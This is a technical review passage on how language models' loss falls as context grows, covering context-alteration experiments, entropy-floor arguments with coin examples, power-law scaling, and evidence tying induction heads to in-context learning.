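Khandelwal and colleagues tested LSTMs by reordering and replacing words in a 300-token context. Shuffling or reversing the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with a random passage raised it. The models were therefore using the distant words but not their order, which is enough to identify a text's topic but not to work out relations that depend on word order, such as who acted on whom.

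The transformers that O'Connor and Andreas trained relied more on order. For each alteration, they calculated the share of the benefit that it removed:

share removed = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

They calculated it separately for the first 256 tokens after the altered passage and for the next 256.

| Alteration to the 512 earlier tokens | Share removed, first 256 tokens | Share removed, next 256 tokens |
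|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within three-word groups | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the source text | 55% | 69% |

The last row is the most useful for interpreting a fall in loss. The substitute usually comes from the same article, so it has a similar subject and style, and probably some of the same names. It still provides less than half of the benefit, so most of the benefit comes from something more specific than knowing what kind of text this is. But little of the benefit seems to depend on grammar. For the first 256 tokens, deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% of it.

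The effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. Lengthening the context from 256 tokens to 768 lowered perplexity by about 4%, which is a fall in loss of about 0.04 nats, so 14% of the benefit is only about 0.006 nats. In the later tokens, keeping only the content words gave a lower loss than keeping the whole text. Extra words cannot make a perfect predictor worse, and O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

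They also tested models without retraining, as most researchers would have to do. Deleting words then did much more harm, even where the tests with retraining had shown that little information was lost. Khandelwal and colleagues did not retrain either, so they describe their losses as upper bounds. Losses measured with unrelated text are also upper bounds, because the text can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. If a clean cut and an unrelated passage give similar losses, missing information probably explains the difference from the full-context loss. If the unrelated passage gives a much higher loss, it is probably misleading the model, and the clean cut is the better baseline.

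### Several documents in one context

When a context contains several unrelated documents, a token's position no longer matches the amount of useful text before it. If every document is 400 tokens long and the first one starts at the beginning of the context, the token at position 500 is only 100 tokens into the second document. If the loss falls by 0.12 nats each time the useful text doubles, the score would be about 0.12 nats instead of 0.4.

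In practice, documents vary in length and contexts often begin partway through one, so the jumps at the boundaries blur into a flatter curve. The size of the effect can be roughly calculated by assuming that the loss falls by 0.12 nats with each doubling of the text from the same document, and that text from other documents neither helps nor hurts. If documents are 1,000 tokens long and contexts start at random points, half of the tokens at position 500 have a document boundary in their context, compared with 5% at position 50. The boundaries lower the score from 0.40 to about 0.32, or to about 0.24 with 500-token documents, although the model is the same.

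In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) show how the loss changes around a single boundary. They took about 8,000 tokens from a book, had one of their models continue it for another 8,000, and measured the loss of a different model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined text. The loss jumped where the generated text began, then gradually fell, probably because Qwen was adapting to the new style. A boundary between two unrelated documents should have a similar effect.

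This is why the previous section's procedure uses one document at a time. A researcher who has only packed text should at least count positions from the start of each document. Blocking attention across document boundaries is not enough, because it doesn't give the tokens after a boundary any more usable text. Kapl and colleagues trained all their models on packed text and blocked attention across boundaries only for the largest. They evaluated every model on single documents, so packing does not distort the positions on their curves. But it may have affected how the smaller models learned to treat distant text, which was often irrelevant in training.

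### Contexts of 100,000 tokens and more

Developers of models with very long contexts use the same curve to check whether the extra length helps. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) plotted it up to one million tokens for long documents and ten million for code, and the curve was still falling. The report used the cumulative average, which is the mean loss on all tokens up to a given position. This is smoother than the loss at each position, but it keeps falling after the loss has levelled off. If the loss averages 3 nats over the first 1,000 tokens and 2 nats from then on, the cumulative average is 2.1 at token 10,000 and 2.01 at token 100,000. Checking whether distant text helps the model predict token 100,000 requires the loss around that position.

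Tandon and colleagues plotted the loss at each position in books, for contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. They wanted to know whether a model could do without full attention, which lets every token attend to all earlier ones but takes more computation as the text gets longer. Their models have 3 billion parameters and attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. To make up for this, the models use test-time training, which means they continue training on the text and update some of their weights after every 1,000 tokens. This is not strictly in-context learning, because the weights change, but the loss curves can still be compared.

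The model with test-time training had a lower loss than the one with full attention at every position, at both context lengths. Most of the advantage was on the earlier tokens, and little remained by the end. Some of it appeared within the first 1,000 tokens, before the first update, when the two models do the same calculations with different weights. Better use of earlier text therefore does not fully explain the lower loss. Tandon and colleagues suggest that fixed weights have to suit the whole context at once, whereas their model's weights can focus on the next stretch of text. On an early-minus-late measure such as the token-loss difference, the model with full attention would score higher, because its loss starts higher and ends almost as low.

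The two lengths also show that it is unsafe to extrapolate a loss curve to longer contexts. The gap had nearly closed at 32,000 tokens, but in the models trained for 128,000 tokens it closed only near the end of the longer context. The loss at a given position therefore depends on the length a model was trained for as well as on the text before it.

The models ranked very differently on a retrieval test, in which they had to find a short passkey hidden in a long irrelevant text. At 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention succeeded 99% of the time and the one with test-time training 6%. A model limited to the last 8,000 tokens, with no test-time training, succeeded 50%, 26%, 13% and 7% of the time as the text doubled from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. These rates almost exactly match the chance that the passkey was in the last 8,000 tokens. Test-time training gave nearly the same rates,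 so it lowered the average loss without preserving this kind of detail. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) also cites several studies in which perplexity on long texts predicted comprehension poorly.

The position problem is also harder to avoid at these lengths, because few documents are long enough. Tandon and colleagues found that most web texts of more than 128,000 tokens were of low quality, so they turned to books, where the 100,000th token may be deep in the plot. Holding the target fixed also works at these lengths. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) repeatedly doubled the context available to three long-context models, from 2,000 tokens to 64,000. Perplexity fell at every step. In almost all cases, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and they always outnumbered those that became harder. The paper concludes that the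 benefit is spread over a large number of tokens. The count alone is weak evidence for this, since any change to the context will raise many probabilities and lower many others. Adding up the falls in loss, token by token, would show whether most of the benefit came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

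## How much the loss of a perfect predictor would fall

Holding the target token fixed shows how much of the fall in loss comes from the extra context. A perfect predictor, one that knew the exact probability of every continuation, would also show this fall in most kinds of text. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained well enough to predict the next token must therefore show falling loss, whatever its architecture. How far a perfect predictor's loss would fall, and why, depends on the source of the text.

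### Why the entropy floor cannot rise

The entropy floor at a position is the lowest mean loss that any predictor could reach there. Suppose that in some context the true probability of each possible next token is p, and a model gives it probability q. The model's mean loss in that context is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the text. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every token. The floor at a position is the average of the first term over all the contexts that can precede it.

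A source of text is stationary if the probability of any string of tokens is the same wherever in the text the string begins. Write F(n) for the floor on the nth token, Xₙ, and H(A | B) for the mean loss of a perfect predictor of A that knows B. Then, for a stationary source,

F(n + 1) = H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₂, …, Xₙ)

H(Xₙ₊₁ | X₂, …, Xₙ) = H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) = F(n)

The first line holds because a perfect predictor can ignore X₁, so knowing it cannot raise the mean loss. The second holds because the source is stationary, so shifting every symbol one place to the left doesn't change the probabilities. The floor therefore falls or stays level as the context grows, and since it cannot go below zero, it approaches a limit, called the entropy rate.

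The proof covers the average loss over everything the source can produce, so the loss on a particular text may well rise. It also covers only a perfect predictor. A real model's loss is the perfect predictor's loss plus the model's own error, which can grow with position if the model handles long contexts badly. The proof also assumes a stationary source, and real documents are not quite stationary because they have beginnings and ends.

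### Falling loss when the predictor knows the rule

Riechers and colleagues tested their argument on artificial sources simple enough for them to calculate the floor exactly. In three of these the predictor can know everything about how the source works before the sequence starts:

- A biased coin produces tosses that don't depend on one another.
- The Golden Mean process produces 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row.
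- The Even process always puts an even number of 1s between one 0 and the next.

The table gives the floor for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and for versions of the other two in which every free choice is fifty-fifty. The losses are in bits because the floor for a fair toss is exactly 1 bit (0.69 nats).

| Source | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
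| Biased coin | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Golden Mean process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Earlier tosses of the coin don't help predict the next one, so a perfect predictor's loss is flat across the context. In the Golden Mean process, only the previous token matters. A 1 is always followed by a 0, so the loss after a 1 is zero. After a 0, both tokens are equally likely, so the loss is 1 bit. Two-thirds of the tokens are 0s, so the perfect predictor's average loss falls to 0.667 bits at the second token and stays there.

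The Even process has an equally simple rule, but its floor falls gradually. A predictor that starts in the middle of a run of 1s cannot tell whether the next token must be a 1 to complete a pair or can be a 0. Once the first 0 appears, it can always determine which case applies. The chance that no 0 has appeared yet halves every two tokens, and so does the distance between the floor and its limit. The floor falls because the predictor is working out its position in a pattern it already knows, without learning any rule from the context.

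Riechers and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on these sources, with contexts of 100 tokens, and averaged the loss at each position over 200,000 sequences. During training, the measured losses fell until they nearly matched the calculated curves. In the coin experiments described below, the match depended on a special token at the start of every sequence. Without it, two-layer and five-layer models both fit the curves badly at the first few positions. Riechers and colleagues think the models used the start token as an attention sink. The start token matters for curves that begin at the first token, but much less for a score that begins at position 50.

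In another of their experiments, the source looks more like text. Each sequence consists of filler words in which "Mr." appears now and then, always followed by "Dursley" in half of the sequences and by "Wonka" in the rest. A good predictor has to guess the first name but can predict the later ones from it. A transformer and a recurrent network both learned to do this, although the recurrent network has no attention heads and so cannot form induction heads. After training, the two had very similar losses at every position. At least on this source, the shape of the final loss curve reflected the data and did not show which mechanism the model used.

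### Two known coins and one unknown coin

Unlike in the Even process, each sequence in the name experiment comes from one of several sources, and the predictor has to infer which. The effect of this is clearest with coins.

Suppose each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, and the predictor knows that one lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The loss on the first toss is 1 bit. If it is a head, the chance that the coin is the first one rises to 0.9, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the mean loss on the second toss is 0.680 bits. With probability 0.82 the first two tosses agree, and the mean loss on the third is then 0.499 bits. If they disagree, which has probability 0.18, the coins are equally likely again and the loss on the third toss is 1 bit. Averaged over both cases, the mean loss on the third toss is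 0.589 bits. As the number of tosses grows, the mean loss approaches 0.469 bits, which is the mean loss of a predictor told which coin it is.

Now suppose each sequence has its own coin, with a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After n tosses with k heads, the perfect predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its mean loss is again 1 bit on the first toss, then 0.918 on the second and 0.874 on the third. With more tosses, the loss approaches exactly half a nat, or about 0.721 bits, which is the mean loss of a predictor that knows each coin's bias.

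The excess loss is the distance from the floor at a given toss to its limit:

| Excess loss (bits) | 1st toss | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known coins | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.106 |

With two known coins, the excess roughly halves at each toss. The total excess, which is its sum over the whole sequence, cannot exceed 1 bit, because identifying one of two equally likely coins takes only 1 bit of information. The first four tosses account for 0.92 bits.

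With an unknown bias, the excess shrinks much more slowly. Riechers and colleagues show that after n tosses it is approximately 1/(2n) nats, so it halves when the number of tosses doubles. The sum grows roughly as half the natural logarithm of n, in nats. It has no upper limit, because a bias can have any number of decimal places and a predictor can always learn a little more about them from more tosses. The sum is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses and 4.4 after 1,000, and each further tenfold increase adds 1.7.

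The token-loss difference would reflect almost none of this. Between positions 50 and 500, the perfect predictor's loss would fall by practically nothing for the two known coins and by less than 0.01 nats for the unknown one. With the unknown coin, the predictor does learn a quantity it did not know, but most of the benefit comes before position 50.

The loss can even rise while the predictor learns. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from N coins with evenly spaced biases, then measured the loss on sequences from the fair coin alone. The loss rose at first, because if the first toss is a head, the best guess is that the coin favours heads, which is right on average over all the coins but wrong for this one. For a predictor trained on very many coins, their formula gives losses of 1, 1.085, 1.104, 1.103 and 1.095 bits on the first five tosses of a fair coin. The loss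 then falls back towards 1 bit, and the transformers' losses followed the same pattern.

This is consistent with the proof, because the floor falls for the mixture of coins as a whole, and the fair coin is only one part of that mixture. But a researcher who tests a model on a single kind of text could find that the loss rises with context even though the model is using the context as well as possible. On the fair coin, any score that started from the first toss would be negative.

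### From coins to tasks

The same reasoning applies to any collection of sources, such as tasks, authors or kinds of document. Let S be the source of a given sequence. Over n tokens, a perfect predictor that has to work out the source loses more than one that already knows it, and the difference is

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | S) = I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ ln N

Here I is the mutual information, the amount that the tokens reveal about the source, and N is the number of sources. If the loss would stay constant for a predictor that knew the source, the difference approaches the total excess, which is therefore at most ln N nats. For a thousand known tasks, the total excess is at most 6.9 nats, summed over the whole context. If the loss would fall even for a predictor that knew the source, as in the Even process, that fall adds to the total.

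There is no such ceiling for unknown quantities. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) showed that a source with k unknown parameters has a total excess of about (k/2) ln n nats after n observations. This is because n observations typically determine a parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√n. Narrowing the margin by a factor of √n yields ln √n, or (1/2) ln n, nats of information for each of the k parameters. The excess on the nth token is then about k/(2n) nats. The result holds only when there are many more observations than parameters and every parameter affects the data.

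Bialek and colleagues also identified sources whose total excess grows faster than any multiple of ln n, as a power of n. They illustrated the three kinds of growth with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. When neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength, the total excess stayed constant. When the strength was redrawn at random every 400,000 spins, it grew logarithmically, because the predictor had one new number to learn in each stretch. When distant spins also influenced each other, with many random strengths, it grew as a power of n, because longer stretches of the chain revealed weaker and more distant influences, so there were always more parameters to learn.

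For a stationary source, a perfect predictor's expected loss cannot rise as the context grows. To score 0.4 nats, the predictor must have a loss 0.4 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50. Its loss at each of the first 50 positions must then be at least 0.4 nats above the limit it approaches, so the total excess, which is the information it has to gain from the context, is at least 20 nats. If all of that came from identifying one of N known sources, N would have to be at least e²⁰, or about 485 million.

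Only 29 independent yes-or-no facts about a document are needed to give 537 million combinations. Such facts include whether the text is fiction, whether the spelling is British and whether the narrator is a character. A model could know all these distinctions from training, so the size of a typical score is no evidence that the model has learned anything from the context beyond which combination it is dealing with.

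### The power law in ordinary text

In ordinary text the loss falls for much longer than it does with two coins. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls roughly as a power law in position over 1,024 tokens. They suggested that the power law could come from correlations in language that weaken as a power of distance, or that it could be a general feature of how transformers are built and trained.

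Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They trained several kinds of model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. As they increased the amount of training data, the early part of the loss curve approached a common shape for each collection. It fell as n^−γ, with γ about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, so each doubling of the context cut the loss by about 20% and 17% respectively. On the stories, different transformer designs gave consistent values of γ. The curves also agreed with those of Mamba, which is not a transformer, and of a method that predicts by looking up matching strings in the training text.

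They then used γ to predict how quickly models improve with more training data:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. They measured β as 0.88 for the stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia.
2. With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
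3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the entropy floor for a context of that length.
4. The part of the loss that more data can remove should therefore shrink as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted exponents are 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, and both agree well with the improvement measured in trained models. This agreement is notable because the formula has no adjustable parameters and connects the fall in loss across the context with the fall in loss from more training data.

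But the test covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, and the early power law cannot continue unchanged. If it did, with γ = 0.265, a loss of 3.2 nats at position 50 would fall to 1.7 at position 500, giving a score of 1.5 nats. Olsson and colleagues measured a score of about 0.4 nats. The differences in text and tokens are hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

Part of the early fall in loss may also come from the models rather than the text. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modest models trained on contexts of 8 tokens could beat their largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because the short-context models could devote all their capacity to those tokens. The larger models' loss was therefore well above a perfect predictor's at the start of the context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) similarly found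 that four models disagreed noticeably on web text with less than 100 characters of context, while three of the four agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. A loss curve that starts at the first token thus exaggerates how far a perfect predictor's loss falls.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements of long contexts. They held the target text fixed and repeatedly doubled the context before it, using four open models on 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. Each of about twelve doublings lowered the loss, but by less than the one before. The reduction per doubling shrank as a power of the context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. At an exponent of 0.3, each doubling lowers the loss by about 81% as much as the previous one. A fall of 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500 would then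 consist of about 0.15 nats up to position 100, 0.12 from 100 to 200, 0.10 from 200 to 400 and 0.03 from 400 to 500.

Lufkin and colleagues also measured how much information one stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length. This grew as a power of the length, with exponents of 0.56 to 0.66. That puts books and scientific documents in the fastest-growing of Bialek and colleagues' three classes, at least over the lengths they measured. The curves were nearly the same for targets a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a document. Long documents therefore come close to the stationarity that the proof requires, once past the beginning.

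But the power law does not hold for every kind of text. In computer code, the gain from each doubling of the context stayed flat until the context reached about 1,000 bytes. In formal proofs written in Lean, the gain rose until the context reached a few hundred bytes, then declined. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on poetry seemed to level off, while the loss on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters.

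### Whether the shape can separate recognition from learning

In the coin examples, the excess loss vanishes quickly when the predictor only has to recognise one of a few known sources, but when it has to learn an unknown quantity, the excess shrinks slowly and its sum grows without limit. A researcher might therefore hope to tell from the shape of a loss curve which of the two a model is doing.

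The test fails once there are many known sources. Take 99 coins with biases of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After 500 tosses of a nearly fair coin, the share of heads still has a standard error of about 0.022, which is too large to distinguish the coin from its neighbours. The predictions are therefore almost the same as if the bias could be any number. For a coin of unknown bias, the total excess after 500 tosses is about 2.7 nats, well below the ceiling of ln 99 = 4.6 nats for the 99 coins. The two cases must eventually diverge, but the unknown coin would need more than 20,000 tosses to reach that ceiling. Riechers and colleagues found the same pattern in trained transformers. With three coins, the excess on the fair coin eventually shrank exponentially, but as they added coins, the average excess came to look like a power law.

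Another difficulty is that calculating an excess requires knowing the loss the curve would approach with unlimited context, and nobody knows this for English. Lufkin and colleagues recount that Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text in 1951 and concluded that the uncertainty per letter was approaching a limit between 0.6 and 1 bit. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted the same data as a power law approaching zero. Lufkin and colleagues avoid the problem by using only differences in loss between context lengths, in which the unknown limit cancels. One can tell from these differences how fast the benefit of context declines, but not what kind of information provides it.

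Even a perfectly measured curve would not distinguish learning a parameter from following a long-range pattern in a source one already knows. Bialek and colleagues considered a source with k unknown parameters whose tokens would still depend on each other over long distances if the parameters were known. If these dependencies alone add (k*/2) ln n nats to the total excess, that total is ((k + k*)/2) ln n, so the curve depends only on the sum of k and k*. Their example is again a chain of spins, which can be described as spins that influence each other at long range or as spins that all respond to one unknown field shared by the whole chain. In some cases the two descriptions are exactly equivalent.

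Scheibner and colleagues consider two explanations of their curves for English. Words thousands of characters apart may depend on each other directly, or each text may have some hidden property, such as its topic, which the model estimates more and more precisely as it reads. They point out that, because the loss keeps falling, the second explanation requires text to be very predictable once its hidden property is fully known, at less than half a bit per character.

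*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) shows that the second account can reproduce the measured curves. In this model, a language has a known grammar with a huge number of rules, and each document has its own setting, on or off, for every rule. The first time a document uses a rule, it reveals that rule's setting, which gives ln 2 nats of information. The excess loss is therefore ln 2 times the expected number of new rules used by the next token. That number declines slowly, because a document keeps using rules it has not used before. De Giuli fitted the formula to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues for four models and three kinds of text.

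The fit is better evidence about what loss curves can prove than about English. De Giuli read the data off published graphs, let the parameters vary, and assumed that a predictor that knew the settings would gain little from more context. That assumption rules out the rival account without testing it. But the result shows that loss can fall slowly over a long stretch of context when the predictor knows every rule in advance and uses the context only to learn which ones apply.

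Recognition also differs little from learning when there are enough known possibilities. A predictor that works out thousands of settings for a new document will almost certainly find a combination that was not in its training data. We could describe this as recognising thousands of familiar features or as learning one new grammar, and the loss curve would be the same either way.

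## What the link with induction heads rests on

Researchers have to observe a mechanism as it forms, change it, or remove it to find out whether it makes a model's loss fall, because they can't tell from the shape of the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues did all three with induction heads, and their study is the main reason for linking those heads with the token-loss difference.

### The abrupt rise during training

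"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analyses 34 transformers, each from a single training run. The small models have one to six layers. Some have ordinary transformer layers, which contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes the vector at each position separately. The others are attention-only models, which have no MLPs and are much easier to analyse. The full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.

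Olsson and colleagues used checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. They had 200 for each small model and 14 or 15 for each full-scale one. At each checkpoint they measured the loss on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and tested the attention heads for prefix matching.

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. In the small models the rise came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed abruptly during this rise. The training curve also had a bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never acquired much in-context learning.

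Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final score appears in this window, and note that one might naively credit induction heads with that share. From the rounded figures, we can conclude only that the share is at least 62%, since the score rises from 0.15 to 0.4. Either figure is an upper estimate of what induction heads contributed at that point, because it includes anything else that improved in the same window.

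The timing is also less precise than it looks for the full-scale models, because their checkpoints came only at each doubling of the number of training steps. The four smallest have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which is inside the window. Two changes that appear between the same pair of checkpoints could be more than a billion tokens apart.

A change in the training settings is an unlikely explanation for the jump. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and this period overlaps with the small models' window. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no jump.

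A shared cause is harder to rule out. An induction head uses the output of another head in an earlier layer. If models first learn to combine heads across layers when induction heads form, other mechanisms that depend on such combinations could appear at the same time and account for much of the improvement in in-context learning. Most of the individual predictions that changed involved repeated text, which supports the role of induction heads, but that check used a single passage from a novel.

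### Making induction heads easier or harder to form

For evidence other than timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. An attention head weights an earlier position by how well the key vector computed there matches the query vector computed at the current position. In a standard one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" contains no information about the "Mrs" before it, so a query from a later "Mrs" has nothing to match.

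The "smeared key" model mixes each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

kⱼ is the key at position j, and α is a number that each head learns during training. σ converts α into a share between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, its query matches that key and the head attends to "Dursley". The change affects only the keys, so the head still collects information about "Dursley" there and can raise the probability of that token, using one layer instead of the usual two.

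If induction heads cause the rise in the score, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the rise, and a two-layer model with smeared keys might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the explanation that induction heads cause the rise. The one-layer model acquired in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and the rise came earlier in the two-layer model than in an otherwise identical model with normal keys.

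The one-layer result also bears on the shared-cause explanation, because a one-layer model has no earlier heads to build on, so no other combination of heads across layers can explain its rise. However, smeared keys let a head use the preceding token for any purpose, not only copying. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models.

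*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* reports an intervention in the opposite direction. It adds a penalty to the training loss of two-layer models:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention to tokens that followed an earlier match)

The second term is computed on repeated sequences of random tokens, and λ sets its strength. With λ at 0.001 or 0.01, the best prefix-matching score in the model hardly rose during 10 billion tokens of training, and the token-loss difference was lower than in the unpenalised model. The penalty may have had side effects, though. Around the time when induction heads would normally have formed, the token-loss difference dropped sharply and briefly became negative, meaning that the penalised models predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. The paper suggests that copying had begun to emerge and briefly raised the penalty. A model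 trained with this penalty differs from an ordinary model in more than its lack of induction heads.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides a cleaner test in a much simpler system, a small transformer trained on the artificial task of finding the label that goes with an item earlier in the context. The paper reduces the model's training to 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction head. The training loss falls as those three grow. When the other 16 are disabled, the induction head still forms, and slightly faster. In this setting, then, it doesn't depend on a wider change in the model. However, the task requires induction, while ordinary text rewards many other skills.

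### Removing heads from small models

The strongest evidence comes from ablations. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 of them on the small models, removing one head at a time and recomputing the losses. They first ran each text through the intact model and recorded every head's attention weights. Then they ran the text again, setting one head's output to zero and making all the other heads use the recorded weights.

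This isolates the information a head passes on from its effect on where later heads attend. The method therefore largely misses the contribution of previous token heads, which support induction by changing where the induction head attends.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the abrupt rise to the end of training. Removing an induction head also seemed to partly undo the changes in individual tokens' losses during the rise, shifting those losses in roughly the opposite direction.

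Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model gains more from the context, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens and the score rises.

Attention-only models suit this method because their output is close to a sum of separate contributions, one from each head and one that depends only on the current token. The current-token term cannot use the context, so any in-context learning has to come from the heads. In models with MLPs, the contributions are no longer separate. Removing a head changes the input to later MLPs and may disrupt them even if the head did nothing useful with the context. An MLP may also use two heads but work nearly as well with one, so removing either head alone has little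 effect and both look unimportant.

The small models with MLPs gave some odd results. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the four-layer model, the effects of removing heads were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models, and Olsson and colleagues could not say why.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a similar problem in eight small open models, using a test of copying instead of the token-loss difference. Removing the strongest induction head did clearly more harm than removing random heads in three models, but had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 models. The weak effect may only mean that those models have other heads like the one removed. But removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm as removing the head, or more, so we cannot use an ablation to attribute the copying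 to attention heads alone.

It is also unclear how much of an induction head's contribution comes from exact copying. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described tests on two-layer attention-only models. He replaced a head's attention with a simple rule and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this prevented. For the previous token head, always attending to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches brought this to about 75%. Even in these very small models, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution came from attention that the rules don't describe.

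*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out a more general limit of ablation in its review of this evidence. Ablating a head in a trained model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment addresses the second claim, because it changes when induction heads can form and the score changes with them.

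### The same pattern in other models

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with 3.4 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which estimates how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, and placed a boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off. They did not use the token-loss difference to set these boundaries.

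| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention to the previous token rose in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two induction heads formed in the second layer, and the token-loss difference rose |

The last stage corresponds to about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. These four stages recurred in five training runs with different random starting points.

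The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to combine in the second stage, before their attention or the model's predictions changed measurably. This counts somewhat against the idea that the score jumps as soon as heads in different layers start to combine. Hoogland and colleagues also noticed a bump in the loss of a one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, so a bump in the training curve is not enough to show that induction heads have formed.

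The same coincidence appears in Pythia, a family of open models with MLPs and published checkpoints from early in training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* examined Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their scores rose most steeply between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. The paper also compared one-layer and two-layer models built like GPT-2. The scores of these two models began to diverge between 32 and 64 million tokens, as the two-layer model was forming induction heads. This was about thirty times earlier than in Pythia.

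Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this difference. They trained models with different batch sizes (the number of texts per weight update) and context lengths. Writing B for the batch size and C for the context length in tokens, they found that induction heads start to form after about N training tokens, where

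N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This gives 19 million tokens for batches of 4 texts with 1,024 tokens each, and 820 million for Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each. Both figures refer to the start of the rise in prefix matching, so the steepest part should come later. The predictions correlate with the observed values at r = 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference.

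The formula doesn't work for every set-up. It predicts that induction heads in Hoogland and colleagues' model would start to form after about 1,400 steps, but they started after about 8,500. That model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and no MLPs, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing.

Given this finding, the agreement in timing among Olsson and colleagues' models is not very surprising. The models shared a context length, and the full-scale ones took in the same number of tokens per step until about 2.1 billion tokens, so models of different sizes would be expected to form induction heads at about the same time. The heads and the score still change together when a different training set-up moves the change from billions of tokens to tens of millions, which is stronger evidence for the link.

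### The repetition that induction heads need

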